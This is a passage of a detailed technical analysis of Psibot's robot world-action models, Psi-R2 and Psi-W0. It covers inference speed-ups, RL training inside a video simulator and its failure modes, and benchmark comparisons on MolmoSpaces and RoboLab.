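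The number is plausible for simple work. Ψ0 learned each of its household tasks from 80 demonstrations. When Zhou and colleagues cut the demonstrations from 200 to 50 for each real-world task, such as stacking bowls or storing blocks, Simple-WAM still succeeded in 69.6% of trials, compared with 37.2% for the version that skipped predicting the future. But researchers have used much more data for objects that are difficult to handle. NVIDIA recorded 33 hours of shirt folding for DreamZero, and the Fast-WAM towel test used 60 hours of demonstrations.

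Phone assembly is also a poor fit for these models. Ye and colleagues write that DreamZero struggles with tasks that need sub-centimetre precision, such as inserting a key, although they cite another world action model with promising results at millimetre tolerances. They also expect robots with more joints to need more data, because the link between a picture and the joint movements behind it becomes more complicated. Psibot's hand has 16 driven joints, whereas a two-jaw gripper mostly opens and closes. But Ye and colleagues think human-like hands may benefit more from recordings of people, which Psibot is relying on.

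Psibot's website has demonstration videos, but the company hasn't published success rates for phone assembly, packaging or box folding, the number of attempts, or how often a person had to step in. A robot that folds 60% of boxes correctly could produce the same video as one that folds 99%, but only the second would be useful on a production line. The best available clue is the robot's low success at phone assembly when Psibot used converted human recordings instead of a few dozen robot recordings. The robot recordings evidently supply something that the human ones don't, but this doesn't establish how well the robot does with them.

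### From 2.2 seconds to a tenth of a second

*World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026), a survey, lists efficient inference among the field's main unsolved problems. Psi-R2 originally took 2.2 seconds for one inference, the complete calculation from camera image to actions. A hand moving at 0.5 metres per second travels 1.1 metres in that time. Psibot has since cut the delay to less than 100 milliseconds, in which the same hand moves less than 5cm. Psibot names three main techniques without giving details, but NVIDIA used the same three on DreamZero and explains how they work.

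The DiT normally runs once for every denoising step, but its estimates often point in nearly the same direction from one step to the next. When they do, caching lets the software reuse the last estimate instead of running the DiT again. For DreamZero, this reduced the number of runs from 16 to four.

Compilation reorganises the program without changing the calculation. A neural network normally runs as a long series of small operations, and the main processor has to start each one on the graphics chip. A compiler merges many of these operations and records the whole sequence, so the chip can replay it without waiting for the main processor.

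Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer digits. Five billion parameters take up 10 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 2.5 gigabytes at four bits, so the chip has less data to move and can calculate faster. Rounding the numbers introduces errors, so NVIDIA reduced most of DreamZero to four bits but kept the most sensitive operations at eight or 16.

These three techniques probably don't account for Psibot's whole improvement. The company reports a speed-up of at least 22 times, but the same techniques made DreamZero only about seven times faster on NVIDIA's newest hardware. A sevenfold speed-up would cut Psibot's 2.2 seconds to about 0.3. Ye and colleagues cut DreamZero's time from 5.7 seconds to 150 milliseconds by also dividing the work between two chips, tuning low-level software and reducing the four remaining denoising steps to one.

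Psibot mentions other system-level improvements without listing them, and reducing the number of denoising steps is an obvious candidate. On the same 5-billion-parameter generator, Zhou and colleagues needed 287 milliseconds with ten steps and 75 with one. Psibot may also have started from slower code, or may use a more powerful chip. It doesn't name its hardware, which greatly affects speed. DreamZero needs two data-centre chips to make seven predictions a second, while some VLAs make more than 20 on a consumer graphics card. If Psi-R2 needs hardware similar to DreamZero's, a warehouse robot would require either expensive equipment on board or a fast, reliable connection to a server.

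Making a model faster can also make it less accurate. DreamZero's progress at clearing a table fell from 83% to 52% when the researchers cut the denoising steps from four to one. Extra training, in which the model had to predict clean actions from very noisy video, raised it to 74%. Caching and quantization are also approximations, and an error too small to matter when handling a cloth bag could ruin a phone. Psibot hasn't published success rates from before and after its changes.

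The remaining delay matters less when the robot executes actions in short batches, usually called chunks. One DreamZero prediction contains 48 movements, enough for 1.6 seconds. While the robot carries them out, the computer prepares the next chunk from the latest camera image, and it only has to finish before the current chunk runs out. With 1.6-second chunks, a model that took 2.2 seconds would leave the robot waiting for 0.6 seconds after each one, and a model that took 0.1 seconds would cause no wait.

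New camera images also help to stop errors from building up. After each chunk, DreamZero replaces the frames it predicted with real ones, so a mistake in one prediction doesn't carry over into the next. The robot can still react late, though. If a box starts to slip just after the camera takes a picture, the calculation under way won't account for the slip, and the next one takes another 100 milliseconds. The correction can therefore arrive 200 milliseconds after the slip, by which time a hand moving at 0.5 metres per second has travelled 10cm.

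### Psi-R2.5

Wang had promised successor models for the second half of 2026. In late August, TechNode still named Psi-R2 as the company's policy model. A new version, Psi-R2.5, followed within a month. Psibot rebuilt its training process for this version around "strong pair data", according to *具身智能开始拼高质量数据了！灵初Psi-R2.5用强 Pair Data重做训练链路* (2026), published on the Chinese portal 网易 (NetEase) on 23 September.

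Paired data in this field usually means recordings of a person and a robot doing the same task, matched closely enough for the model to learn how one corresponds to the other. Psibot had already said in March that finding such pairs was important, and the change fits the results from *EgoScale* and *EgoVerse*. It is also compatible with "raw data in, raw data out", because that rule is about how the model processes each recording, so Psibot can still choose its recordings more carefully.

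Psibot introduced Psi-R2 with the size of its dataset, but the headline for Psi-R2.5 was that embodied AI has started to compete on data quality. If performance now depends heavily on matched pairs, the number of pairs will be a better measure of Psibot's progress than its target of a million hours.

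## Psi-W0, the model used as a simulator

Psibot needs a second video model because Psi-R2, which also predicts video, can't show what happens when an action fails. Psibot trains Psi-R2 only on purposeful, successful attempts. In those recordings, when a hand closes around a box and rises, the box rises too, and there are no examples of a hand gripping 3cm too high and leaving the box on the table.

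Psibot therefore trains Psi-W0 to predict the result of whatever action it receives, good or bad:

p(future frames | current image, instruction, actions)

In principle, engineers could calculate this from Psi-R2 by dividing the joint probability of the frames and actions by the probability of the actions alone. But for a movement that never occurs in successful recordings, both probabilities are close to zero, and a tiny error in either can make the result very wrong. Reinforcement learning (RL) needs predictions for such movements because it improves a policy by comparing attempts that worked with attempts that didn't.

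Psi-W0 starts from the same Wan2.2 video generator as Psi-R2 and trains on recordings in the same format. According to *From Human Skill to Robotic Mastery*, Psibot adds about 30% more data from failed attempts. It recorded some of these deliberately, and others came from routine data collection and from running its models. Psibot also wants the data to include meaningless movements, since a policy that is still learning will make some.

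The company doesn't say what the 30% is a share of. If it is 30% of all human and robot recordings, Psibot has about 30,000 hours of failures, more than five times its total robot data, which is hard to believe. If it is 30% of the robot recordings, Psibot has about 1,600 hours of failures. That is more plausible, but it would be less than 2% of everything Psi-W0 trains on.

Psibot also doesn't describe how the actions enter the network. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to do it, in a simulator built from the same generator. The simulator converts the actions into numbers that adjust the generator's internal signals for the matching frames. The actions also replace the generator's usual text input. Psi-W0 keeps the text, which could bias it towards showing success, because an instruction like "lift the carton" describes a success even when the actions would knock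 the carton over.

### Lifting an apple

Psi-W0's most important job is to convert human recordings into robot ones. In Psibot's example, a person picks up an apple. Retargeting gets the robot's joint angles slightly wrong, so the robot might close its fingers off-centre and lose the apple. Psibot corrects the motion in a loop:

1. Psi-R2 learns from the recording and proposes a motion for the robot.
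2. Psi-W0 receives that motion and generates a video of the result, with a robot hand instead of the human one.
3. The attempt gets a score, which is high if the robot has picked up the apple.
4. RL adjusts Psi-R2 so that high-scoring motions become more likely, and the cycle repeats.
5. Psibot selects the best runs and adds them to the training data of both models.

Psibot calls this a data flywheel, because better models should produce better data, which should improve the models again. The company can also vary the simulated scene at random to get more examples from one recording.

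Psibot hasn't disclosed how it calculates the score or which RL algorithm it uses. Jiang and colleagues tried a small image classifier that detected only whether the attempt had succeeded, and a large vision-language model that scored progress. The classifier worked about as well and was much faster.

They then used GRPO, a common algorithm that compares a group of attempts at the same task. If R is the score of one attempt, its advantage is

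A = (R − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the policy makes eight simulated grasps. Three succeed and score 1 each, and the other five score 0. The average is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.52. Each success has an advantage of +1.2 and each failure −0.7, so training makes the successful motions more likely and the others less likely. If all eight fail, every score equals the average and the policy learns nothing. The human recording helps by bringing the first attempts close enough for some to succeed.

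Psibot also uses Psi-W0 to evaluate Psi-R2 during training, by placing the policy in scenes from the human recordings and checking whether it can do the job there. Running the same test on a real robot would require rebuilding each worker's bench.

### The paper behind the loop

Psibot traces the idea to research by its co-founder Chen Yuanpei. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Object-Centric Dexterous Manipulation from Human Motion Data*, trained two robot arms with human-like hands to move household objects along a set path, for example to lift a laptop and put it back on the table. One model learned from motion-capture recordings how a person's wrists would move. RL then trained the finger movements in a conventional physics simulator, with a higher reward the closer the object stayed to its path. The RL policy could also shift each wrist by up to 4cm, because a robot hand may be larger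 than a human one.

The researchers measured how much of the path each object completed. Across nine objects in simulation, their method averaged 72%, compared with 16% for imitating retargeted human fingertip positions and 21% for RL without the human wrist movements. On a real robot with six objects, the method averaged 78%, against 17% for the fingertip method. These gaps show that RL can repair errors left by retargeting, although each policy learned only one path for one object. Small objects such as scissors remained difficult, at 41% in simulation.

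The paper also describes an early version of the flywheel. Chen and colleagues varied the objects' sizes, starting positions and paths, then added the successful runs to the training data for the wrist model. With this step, completion of unfamiliar paths with familiar objects rose from 42.5% to 57.1%.

In the same paper, average completion fell from 72% to about 46% when the researchers also rewarded the robot for matching human fingertip positions. They concluded that human finger motion was unsuitable for training robot actions, yet Psibot now makes gloves to measure it. The two approaches may be compatible, because the 2024 reward kept pulling the robot's fingers towards human positions throughout training, whereas Psibot uses those positions as a starting point that RL can correct. *EgoScale* also found that wrist movements alone were a poor basis for pre-training. Still, the better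 RL becomes at correcting finger movements, the less Psibot should need very precise recordings of them.

Replacing the physics simulator with Psi-W0 saves a lot of work. A conventional simulator needs a digital model of every object, and Psibot's human recordings include 1,382 types of object. The objects in the 2024 paper were all rigid or had simple joints, but a cloth bag has no fixed shape, so an engineer would have to specify how it stretches, folds and slides against itself. Psi-W0 can learn this from recordings of bags.

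The drawback of Psi-W0 is that it produces only video. A physics simulator records exactly where each object is, so it can score an attempt exactly. With Psi-W0, the predicted video can be wrong, and so can the judgement of whether it shows a success.

### How the loop goes wrong

A long simulation tends to drift, because errors in one batch of frames carry over into the next. If every batch had a 97% chance of staying accurate, a run of 20 batches would stay accurate only 54% of the time. Jiang and colleagues found that the visual difference between their simulator's video and the real recording almost doubled, from 0.047 over 128 frames to 0.091 over 512.

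They reduced drift by keeping the first real frame as a fixed reference and by starting some simulated attempts close to the difficult moment, such as just before contact. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) instead uses RL to train the video model itself on long sequences of its own predictions.

Contact is harder to simulate. Whether a grip holds can depend on friction or on a millimetre of overlap that the fingers hide from the camera. When the image doesn't make clear whether the grip will hold, a video model tends to generate the most common outcome in its training data, which is usually success. *MiraBench* (2026) documents a case in which the instruction specified that the robot would fail to lift a milk carton, but Wan2.2 generated a video of a clean lift.

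RL can make such errors much more damaging because it reinforces actions that score highly, even when the high score comes from a simulator error. Suppose Psi-W0 wrongly shows the apple sticking to a finger that only brushes against it. RL will then teach the policy to brush against apples, and the policy's score will rise in the simulator while its performance on a real robot falls. As the policy changes, its movements also become less like those in Psi-W0's training data, so Psi-W0's predictions become less reliable.

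Even random errors matter when Psibot adds simulated runs to its training data. Suppose that 20% of attempts would truly succeed, and that the simulator and its scoring system together recognise 95% of the successes but also pass 10% of the failures. Out of 100 attempts, they accept 19 of the 20 real successes and eight of the 80 failures. The false share is

8 ÷ (19 + 8) = 30%

The share depends heavily on how difficult the task is:

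| True success rate | Attempts accepted, out of 100 | False share of accepted attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 67% |
| 20% | 27 | 30% |
| 50% | 53 | 10% |
| 80% | 78 | 3% |

The filter is therefore least reliable on hard jobs such as phone assembly, where Psibot most needs extra data. Errors can also build up, because if a false success goes back into Psi-W0's training data, it becomes an example of a bad grip that appears to work.

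Psibot guards against this with data on failed attempts. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) suggests that such data helps less than one might expect. Adding a policy's recent failures made a world model less optimistic by 12.4 percentage points, but the model gave lower values to both good and bad actions. Replaying altered versions of recorded actions and checking each outcome worked better. The gap between the values of good and bad actions was 0.282 with correct labels, compared with 0.103 when the researchers labelled every altered replay a failure. Even so, better predictions didn't clearly improve control. The 30% figure therefore matters less than whether Psibot's failures closely match its successes and are labelled accurately.

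Another option is to make the simulator deliberately pessimistic, as *StressDream* (2026) does. In the example with a 20% success rate, suppose this cut the share of failures passed from 10% to 2% and the share of successes recognised from 95% to 70%. Psibot would keep 14 good runs instead of 19, but only about 10% of the accepted runs would actually be failures. That would probably be a good trade, because bad training data is harmful and Psibot could easily replace the lost runs by simulating more attempts.

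### Simulated scores against real ones

Other groups have compared simulated results with real ones. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) describes small video models built for a two-armed robot. For each real task, one person took around six hours to record about 600 short episodes of playing with the objects through the robot. The models ran at 15 frames a second on a consumer graphics card and stayed stable for more than ten minutes.

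The researchers ran policies on four tasks, including threading a rope through clips and sweeping up a pile, from 20 starting positions per task, both in the simulator and on the robot. The correlation between simulated and real scores ranged from 0.85 to 0.99. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores, plotted against each other, fell on a straight line. Simulated scores were slightly too high on three of the four tasks.

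Google DeepMind ran a larger test, described in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). The company adapted its Veo 2 video generator to accept robot movements and compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator accurately ranked eight versions of a policy on five tasks. It also correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would hurt performance more than a new background, and a new background more than extra toys on the table.

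Unlike most of these models, Veo predicted success rates that were too low. It also simulated small objects and contact poorly, and in one video an object appeared from nowhere. Each simulated episode lasted only eight seconds, and people had to watch and score the videos. Psibot's box-folding and phone-assembly jobs take many steps, so eight seconds would cover only part of either job.

Optimism seems to be the more common error. In *DreamTrue* (2026), researchers gave world models 240 sequences of actions from four policies and compared the videos with the true results in a physics simulator. If x is the true success rate and y the predicted one, the baseline model followed

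y = 0.919x + 0.087

A policy that never succeeded would therefore appear to succeed about 9% of the time, close to the 10% of failures counted as successes in the worked example. After the model was trained on what would have happened under different actions, its average error fell from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, and most of the bias disappeared.

*GroundedDream* (2026) found the same pattern when comparing versions of one policy. World models trained mainly on successes overestimated the weaker versions most, which made the differences between versions look smaller than they were. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested seven world models and found that a model could match a policy's success rate without showing how the policy failed. This was true even of the model that tracked success rates best, so an engineer who watched its videos might fix the wrong problem.

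On this evidence, Psibot can probably use Psi-W0 to tell a good version of Psi-R2 from a clearly worse one, but shouldn't rely on the success rates it predicts. Even the ranking may be wrong after RL. The policies that Wang and colleagues and Google DeepMind compared had learned from real robot data, so they couldn't have learned to exploit the simulator's mistakes. If Psibot trains Psi-R2 inside Psi-W0 and then tests it there too, a policy that has learned to exploit an error will score highly. Only trials on a real robot would reveal the problem, and Psibot hasn't published a comparison of Psi-W0's predictions with real results.

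### Training inside the video

Video models can produce useful training data when a person controls the simulated robot. Wang and colleagues had people do this and then trained policies on 100 of the demonstrations per task. One kind of policy scored 87.9% with only simulated data and 90.3% with only real data, and another scored 76.2% with simulated data and 73.6% with real data. The larger π0.5 did noticeably worse with simulated data, scoring 73.1% against 88.8% with real data. The results are encouraging, especially as the tasks included rope, but RL can reward a policy for exploiting the simulator's errors, which a human operator has no reason to do.

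The closest published test of Psibot's loop is therefore *WoVR*, which uses RL and the same 5-billion-parameter generator. Jiang and colleagues trained a VLA inside their simulator and then ran it on two real robots, with 30 trials per task. On a Franka arm, average success at three tasks rose from 51% to 80%. That is an increase from 46 to 72 successes in 90 trials, which is hard to explain by luck. On a less precise AgileX arm, average success rose from 16% to 29%.

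The method also used real experience efficiently. On LIBERO, the researchers allowed each method 2,500 attempts in the original environment per group of tasks. Using those attempts directly for RL raised average success from 40.5% to 44.6%. Training a video model on them and then running RL inside that model raised success to 69.5%.

Folding a towel was much less successful. The policy folded it in six of 30 trials after training, compared with three before. With π0.5 as the policy, the number rose from six to nine. Either gain could be due to chance. Soft objects are one of Psibot's main reasons for replacing the physics simulator, so the result is disappointing, though the AgileX arm also did poorly with rigid objects.

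*WoVR* still needed the original environment after the first round of RL. The researchers used it to collect another 1,000 attempts with the improved policy, then updated the video model with them. *WorldSample* (2026), which mixes real robot experience with generated experience, also found that updating the world model with new attempts was critical. Psibot will probably have to keep running its robots too, because human recordings can't show how a changed policy fails on a robot.

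Researchers at JD.com tried to manage without such updates. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, trained another model to estimate how unreliable each piece of generated video was, on a scale from 0 to 1. If H is that estimate and R the original score, the new score is

R′ = (1 − αH) × R

where α sets the strength of the penalty. With α at 0.3, a success in a video with an unreliability of 0.5 would count as 0.85. On three groups of LIBERO tasks, average success rose from 48.7% to 63.7%, slightly above the 60.9% for a version of *WoVR* without the update. On a real robot, success rose from 27 trials in 40 to 32, which could easily be luck.

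*WorldArena 2.0* (2026) compared seven video models as environments for RL. Training in each model improved the policy, but less than training in the benchmark's own physics simulator. In a bottle-lifting task on a real robot, training in the two leading models raised average progress from 10% to 25% with one and 30% with the other. A good physics simulator is still the better choice where one exists, so the case for Psi-W0 rests on tasks where one is hard to build.

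Psibot's best test of the loop is its attempt to post-train on converted human recordings alone, because there were no robot recordings at that stage to make up for mistakes in the conversion. Errors in predicted contact would explain why this worked for bags but not for phone assembly, which requires a more precise grip. A low initial success rate would make the problem worse, because a larger share of the accepted runs would be false successes.

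### Checking an action before taking it

A robot can also use a world model while it works, to compare several actions before choosing one. Zhou, Chen and colleagues describe a system of this kind from AgiBot in *τ0-WM*. It has a policy and a simulator, both built on the same Wan2.2 generator that Psibot uses, and it was trained on about 27,300 hours of human and robot data. The researchers trained the simulator on extra examples of failures and recoveries, and taught it to assign negative scores to failed parts of a task.

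The policy proposes four actions. A quick check adds noise to each action and measures how well the policy can recover the original, which indicates how closely the action fits what the policy has learned. If even the best action scores poorly, the simulator generates a video and a progress score for each of the four. The policy then receives the most promising predicted future and produces a new action to match it.

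The researchers tested the system on putting a tissue and a pen into a box, with 20 attempts at each and no retries. The policy alone succeeded in 17 of the 40 attempts. Adding the quick check raised this to 20, and then adding the simulator raised it to 24. The simulator accounts for only four extra successes, too few to rule out luck.

This use is safer than RL in one respect, because a wrong prediction affects one decision and doesn't permanently change the policy. But picking the highest of four scores still favours actions that the simulator overrates. Generating four videos also takes time, so AgiBot's system does it only when the quick check fails. Psibot has worked to get Psi-R2's response time below 100 milliseconds, and would have to give up some of that speed to use Psi-W0 this way.

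## Benchmark results and trials in warehouses and factories

The main public comparison of Psi-R2 with rival models is on MolmoSpaces-Bench, a set of simulated household tasks from Ai2, where Psibot claimed first place in April 2026. The company also reports trials with customers, which could be much better evidence, but it has published few figures from them.

Kim, Pumacay and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoSpaces*, describe a collection of more than 230,000 indoor scenes and 130,000 objects. A physics engine calculates whether a grip holds. According to Ai2's *MolmoSpaces, an open ecosystem for embodied AI* (2026), the institute's earlier simulators used "magic grasps", in which the robot held any object that came close enough to its gripper. The benchmark puts robots in homes they have not trained in and has eight basic tasks:

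| Task | What counts as success |
|---|---|
| Pick | lifting the object at least 1cm |
| Pick and place | putting it in or on a container that supports at least half its weight |
| Place by colour | the same, with several containers that differ only in colour |
| Place next to | setting it down within 5cm of a named container |
| Open | opening a drawer, cabinet, microwave or fridge by at least 15% |
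| Close | closing one from halfway to at most 15% open |
| Open a door | opening it by at least 67% |
| Navigate | stopping within 1.5m of an object, with the object in view |

The paper's abstract gives a correlation of 0.96 between simulated and real results, but only for picking. Kim and colleagues compared simulated picking scores with results from 752 picking tasks in RoboArena, a shared benchmark for real robots. They found positive correlations for opening and closing, with wider margins of error, and give no correlation figure for placing. They tested three manipulation models from Physical Intelligence and a family of models called CAP, so the 0.96 correlation is probably based on very few data points.

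Even for picking, a policy that scores 73% in simulation won't necessarily succeed 73% of the time in a real kitchen. Small leads are also unreliable. When Kim and colleagues reworded the picking instruction with phrases common in the models' training data, the gap between π0 and π0.5 shrank from 14 points to less than one.

### Psibot's first place

Machine Heart reported in April that Psi-R2 had the highest "oracle success rate", 46.4 over four tasks, on a ranking that left out models trained on MolmoBot data. Under oracle scoring, which applied to every model in the ranking, an attempt succeeds if the robot meets the condition at any moment before time runs out. A robot that lifts a bottle 2cm and then drops it therefore succeeds at picking, though a warehouse would count that as a failure. Kim and colleagues found that policies sometimes undo their successes in this way.

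Leaving out MolmoBot was reasonable, because its training data came from the same simulation software as the benchmark, and the leaderboard ranks models with such training separately. Ai2's *MolmoBot* (2026) gives 27 March as the date the model was added to the leaderboard, two weeks before Psibot's announcement. However, Psibot drops the qualification about training data in its product manual, which states that Psi-R2 beat Physical Intelligence and NVIDIA to the top of the "global" ranking. MolmoBot also beat π0.5 on a real robot arm, so its advantage doesn't come only from familiarity with the simulator.

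Shen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TiPToP*, reproduce the public leaderboard from about July. They omit opening and closing, so the 46.4 average doesn't appear, but their figures are compatible with it. Psi-R2 scored 73.1% on the original picking task and 41.5% on the original pick-and-place task. If the other two tasks in Psibot's average were opening and closing, Psi-R2 must have averaged

(4 × 46.4 − 73.1 − 41.5) ÷ 2 = 35.5%

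on them. That is a believable score, so Psibot probably did lead this ranking in April.

The lead lasted less than a month. On 8 May, Kumar (2026), in *Achieving SOTA on the MolmoSpaces benchmark with Inference-Time Search*, announced that TiPToP, a system from MIT and the University of Pennsylvania, had reached 46.1%, more than any other method not trained on MolmoBot data. Psibot's 46.4 looks slightly better, but TiPToP's figure covers nine sets of picking and placing tasks, most of them harder. Psi-R2 averages 27.6% on those nine sets, which puts it fourth of six:

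| System | Original pick | Original pick and place | Harder picking | Harder picking, random camera | Three harder placing sets, average | All nine sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiPToP | 68.7% | 33.2% | 50.0% | 47.8% | 33.0% | 46.1% |
| WALL-OSS-0.5 | 73.8% | 46.0% | 47.9% | 30.1% | 16.0% | 41.3% |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 65.5% | 35.2% | 32.3% | 25.7% | 27.7% | 37.8% |
| Psi-R2 | 73.1% | 41.5% | 23.4% | 27.2% | 2.3% | 27.6% |
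| MolmoAct2 | 48.3% | 23.3% | 20.5% | 11.1% | 17.8% | 24.7% |
| π0.5 | 36.4% | 13.6% | 6.4% | 8.0% | 10.9% | 13.6% |

With models trained on the simulator's data included, MolmoBot led at 60.1%. Later entries may have changed the order since July.

According to Ai2's *MolmoBot Benchmarks*, the random-camera set reuses the harder picking scenes but moves the outside camera and changes the rendering software. The table shows that WALL-OSS-0.5, a VLA, lost more than a third of its score under these changes, while Psi-R2 lost nothing. This supports Psibot's claim that a policy built on a video generator copes well with unfamiliar views.

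Unfamiliar objects seem to be a bigger problem. Psi-R2 scored 50.2% on another picking set, in homes with a limited range of objects, but only 23.4% on the harder set, whose homes also contain objects from a much larger and more varied collection. A warehouse with thousands of products poses a similar difficulty.

Psi-R2 did worst at placing objects. On the three harder sets it scored between 1.5% and 2.9%, well below even π0.5. Each set has 1,000 attempts, so chance can't explain this. Cosmos3-Nano, another world action model (WAM), averaged almost 28%, so the weakness isn't common to all WAMs. Shen and colleagues observe that several of the harder sets use complicated descriptions of objects, which end-to-end policies tend to handle badly. Psi-R2 may have misunderstood where to put things, or its developers may have set it up poorly for these tasks.

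Ai2 notes that many models score in single digits on the harder sets, and reports averages of 20.6% for its own MolmoAct 2 and 10.3% for π0.5. Psi-R2's average over the seven harder sets works out at about 19%, which is respectable but comes almost entirely from picking.

### A gripper instead of a hand

The benchmark's standard robot for picking and placing is a Franka FR3 arm with a two-jaw gripper, the Robotiq 2F-85. Teams may use other grippers, and CAP used its own, but Kim and colleagues removed tasks that the standard set-up could not do and acknowledge that this may favour the Robotiq. Psi-R2 most likely used the standard gripper too, although Psibot's robots have hands with 11 or 21 degrees of freedom.

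Since Psibot trains for one robot body, it must have adapted Psi-R2 to another company's arm to enter the benchmark. The version on the leaderboard therefore probably differs from the one that runs on Psibot's own robots. Psibot hasn't described the adaptation or the data it used.

The successful adaptation is still encouraging. On the original picking task, Psi-R2 scored twice as high as the π0.5 entry, which had trained on 350 hours of recordings from the same kind of arm and gripper. Pre-training on human hands evidently didn't prevent Psi-R2 from learning to use a gripper, and may have helped.

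The score provides little evidence about Psibot's product, though. A robot can pass the picking test without moving its fingers separately, controlling its force precisely or keeping up with a production line. None of the eight tasks involves folding a box, handling a cloth bag or fitting a part into a phone. A robot could therefore score high with a poor hand or low with a very good one.

### Language models in charge

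A larger comparison of approaches comes from NVIDIA, whose RoboLab leaderboard covers 120 simulated tasks. Psibot doesn't appear on it, and NVIDIA has paused submissions while it revises the process. NVIDIA reports that the ranking correlates strongly with RoboArena's real-world ranking. On 5 December 2026, the leading entries and some familiar models stood as follows:

| System | Type | All tasks | Complex tasks | Depth input |
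|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMP1 | agentic language model | 86.0% | 79.1% | yes |
| SenseNova-RoboRSI | agentic language model | 57.1% | 50.6% | none listed |
| Lakeside | "LWM" | 51.0% | 42.4% | none listed |
| BiMind v0.5 | VLA | 49.2% | 32.4% | none listed |
| Praxis-1 | WAM | 46.2% | 40.0% | none listed |
| Cosmic | planner with foundation models | 42.3% | 31.8% | yes |
| π0.5 | VLA | 28.0% | 13.5% | none listed |
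| DreamZero | WAM | 25.7% | 14.1% | none listed |

VLAs and WAMs had similar success rates. Out of 1,200 attempts, BiMind succeeded in only 35 more than Praxis-1, and π0.5 in only 28 more than DreamZero. Praxis-1 did better on complex tasks, which have more steps or need more reasoning. "LWM" probably means another kind of world model, in which case a world model narrowly beat every VLA. AMP1 did far better than all of them.

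Psi-R2, like other VLAs and WAMs, is an end-to-end policy. In an agentic system, a language model instead breaks up the task and calls other programs to carry it out. *ACE-Brain-0.5* (2026) describes end-to-end policies as good at producing actions but often weak at spatial reasoning, planning long tasks and judging progress. A robot agent can give each of these jobs to a specialist tool.

*Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026) compares two agents that write a program for each task, using tasks from MolmoSpaces. CaP-Agent0 writes new code each time to locate objects, choose a grip and plan a path, while RATS reuses routines it has already checked. In the matched examples the paper shows, which include picking up a shoe, CaP-Agent0 failed and RATS succeeded.

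NVIDIA's leaderboard doesn't explain how AMP1 works inside. TiPToP has a simpler, fixed sequence, but it illustrates what such tools do and why depth is useful:

1. A camera on the robot's wrist takes two pictures from slightly different positions. A model compares them to estimate the distance to every visible point, and software turns those distances into a 3D map.
2. A second model proposes places to grip the objects on the map.
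3. Gemini Robotics-ER, a vision-language model from Google, identifies the objects and turns the instruction into a goal. "Serve peanut butter crackers on each tray" becomes a list of which packet belongs on which tray.
4. A planner searches for a series of movements that reaches the goal without a collision. If a drinks can blocks one of the packets, the plan moves the can first.
5. The arm carries out the plan without looking again.

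Psi-R2 has to learn all of this from examples, including how far away things are. TiPToP measures the distances and calculates the path, so it needed no robot training data. Shen and colleagues ran it against π0.5 in 165 trials, some real and some simulated. TiPToP succeeded in 98, compared with 55 for π0.5. In the 75 real trials run by an outside team, the lead was smaller, with 42 successes for TiPToP and 27 for π0.5.

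TiPToP's main weakness is that it can't react. In a separate set of 173 trials, 31 of its 55 failures came from a missed or unstable grip, and the arm carried on as if it were holding the object. Agentic systems can look again after each step and try another approach, which probably explains much of the best ones' advantage.

AMP1 uses depth input, which makes comparing it with image-only policies somewhat unfair. But depth alone doesn't explain its lead. SenseNova-RoboRSI came second with no depth input listed, while VoLo, an agent built around a VLA, uses depth and scored only 28.2%.

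These results are awkward for Wang, who told The Next Web that world models aim at "something more consequential" than large language models and chatbots. On RoboLab, a language model with good tools has been more useful to a robot than any world model. The earlier experiment in which GPT-6 Astra painted with a cheap robot arm supports the same conclusion.

Still, the tools matter as much as the language model. A planner can calculate a good path for a rigid object and a tray from their shapes alone, but folding a cloth bag is much harder to calculate. Shen and colleagues suggest using learned policies for steps such as folding and handling cables, and leaving the overall plan to a system like theirs. Psi-R2 could be one of those policies, with a language model above it. The two layers of Psi-R1 divided the work in a similar way. Such a system would combine a language model with a world model,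 though Psibot would own only one part of it.

### Customers and trials

Psibot's best-documented work is in clothing warehouses. Hu reports that robots there scan barcodes and sort many types of product. The job is a good test of dexterity because clothes bend, packages vary, and a robot may have to turn an item over to find its barcode. Psibot also lists labelling, feeding parcels onto a sorting line, and loading parts into the fixtures that hold them during assembly. Its robots can use tools made for people, such as handheld scanners and vacuum pickup tools.

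Most of this seems to be proof-of-concept work, in which a customer tries a robot on a limited job before deciding whether to buy. The customer may pay for such a trial without committing to use the robots every day. According to the manual, Psibot signed its first proof-of-concept deals with major logistics customers in January 2025. Eighteen months later, the manual still described the company's work with logistics and industrial customers as proof-of-concept.

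Psibot had completed a small commercial logistics trial by August, and the work may have progressed since then. Most likely, some customers have paid for trials and few, if any, rely on Psibot's robots for routine work.

Psibot has not published how many robots are at customers' sites, how many items they handle per hour, or how often a person has to help. The logistics firm and the fibre-optic cable maker that have tested its systems are unnamed, and neither appears to have described its results publicly. An order for more robots after a trial would be more informative than any of the demonstrations.

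The manual gives one speed, more than 30 simple two-handed operations a minute. That figure is for ψ-KinStream, a system for recording robot data by teleoperation, so a person was probably controlling the robot. Psi-R2 may not match that pace, and the figure excludes difficult items and time spent recovering from mistakes.

### 99.9% accuracy for 30 days

PsiBot advertises accuracy of "up to 99.9%" and 30 days of continuous operation for its current robot, ψ-SynRobot. It doesn't say what the task was, how many attempts the robot made or how much people helped. "Up to" suggests that the figure is the best result on one job. In a warehouse, "accuracy" could mean, for example, reading the right barcode, choosing the right bin or handling the item without dropping it, and a robot could do well at one of these and badly at another.

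Published success rates for general-purpose policies are much lower than Psibot's. *Spa-Bench* (2026), an October study on real robots, tested how well policies follow instructions about where things are. The best of the three fully tested policies succeeded in 73.3% of trials in familiar conditions and 52.0% in unfamiliar ones. With direct instructions instead of spatial ones, its success rate was 89.2%. A robot trained for one warehouse job should do better, as Generalist's 99% average on its own test tasks suggests, but a 99% success rate would still mean ten times as many failures as Psibot's figure implies.

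Physical Intelligence writes that demonstrations alone can readily get a robot to succeed half the time, but that succeeding every time is very hard, and matching human speed as well is harder still. Part of the reason is that errors compound. If a job has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent, the whole job succeeds with probability

pⁿ

Ten steps at 99% each therefore succeed together 0.99¹⁰ = 90.4% of the time.

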